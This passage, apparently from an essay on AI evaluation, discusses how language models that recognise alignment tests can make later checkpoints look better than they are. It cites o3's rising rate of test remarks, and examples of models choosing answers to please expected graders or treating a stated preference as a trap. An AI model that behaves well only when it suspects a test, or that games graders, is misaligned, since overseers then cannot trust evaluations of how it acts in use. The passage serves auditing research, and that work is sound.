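Comparisons between checkpoints become less reliable if later checkpoints recognise tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 per cent of the tests it takes for real situations and 10 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2 to 20.6 per cent, as the rate of explicit remarks about alignment tests did during o3's training, its overall rate of misbehaviour falls from 39.4 to 33.8 per cent. The model would appear to have improved, although its behaviour in each kind of test had not changed.

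It is less clear how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that it affected the released o3's rate of misaligned behaviour, while other research cited by Kaplan found that it had little effect on several reasoning models. Kaplan's own questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for resembling a test, but the more test-like questions did not show less drift. When he put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt, the unmodified Qwen mentioned being tested on 75 per cent of questions, yet its answers barely changed. These results are reassuring about drift that a model isn't trying to hide, but they don't cover a model that behaves well on purpose when it suspects a test.

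Højmark and colleagues found examples of such reasoning when they stated a grader's preference in the prompt. One model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice, and another treated the stated preference as a trap. Fine-tuning on documents keeps the preference out of the prompt, but a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

Auditors can make the tests resemble ordinary work, for example by adapting tasks from real use, and then check how often each checkpoint reasons about graders or oversight. This is better than looking separately at the answers in which the model mentions a test, because the model may recognise a test without saying so, and the scenarios that prompt such remarks may differ from the others in ways that affect behaviour. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample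 of its staff's recent conversations with Codex, its coding agent. If a checkpoint reasons about graders in a fifth of its test answers and almost never in ordinary work, good results on that test are weak evidence of how it behaves in use.
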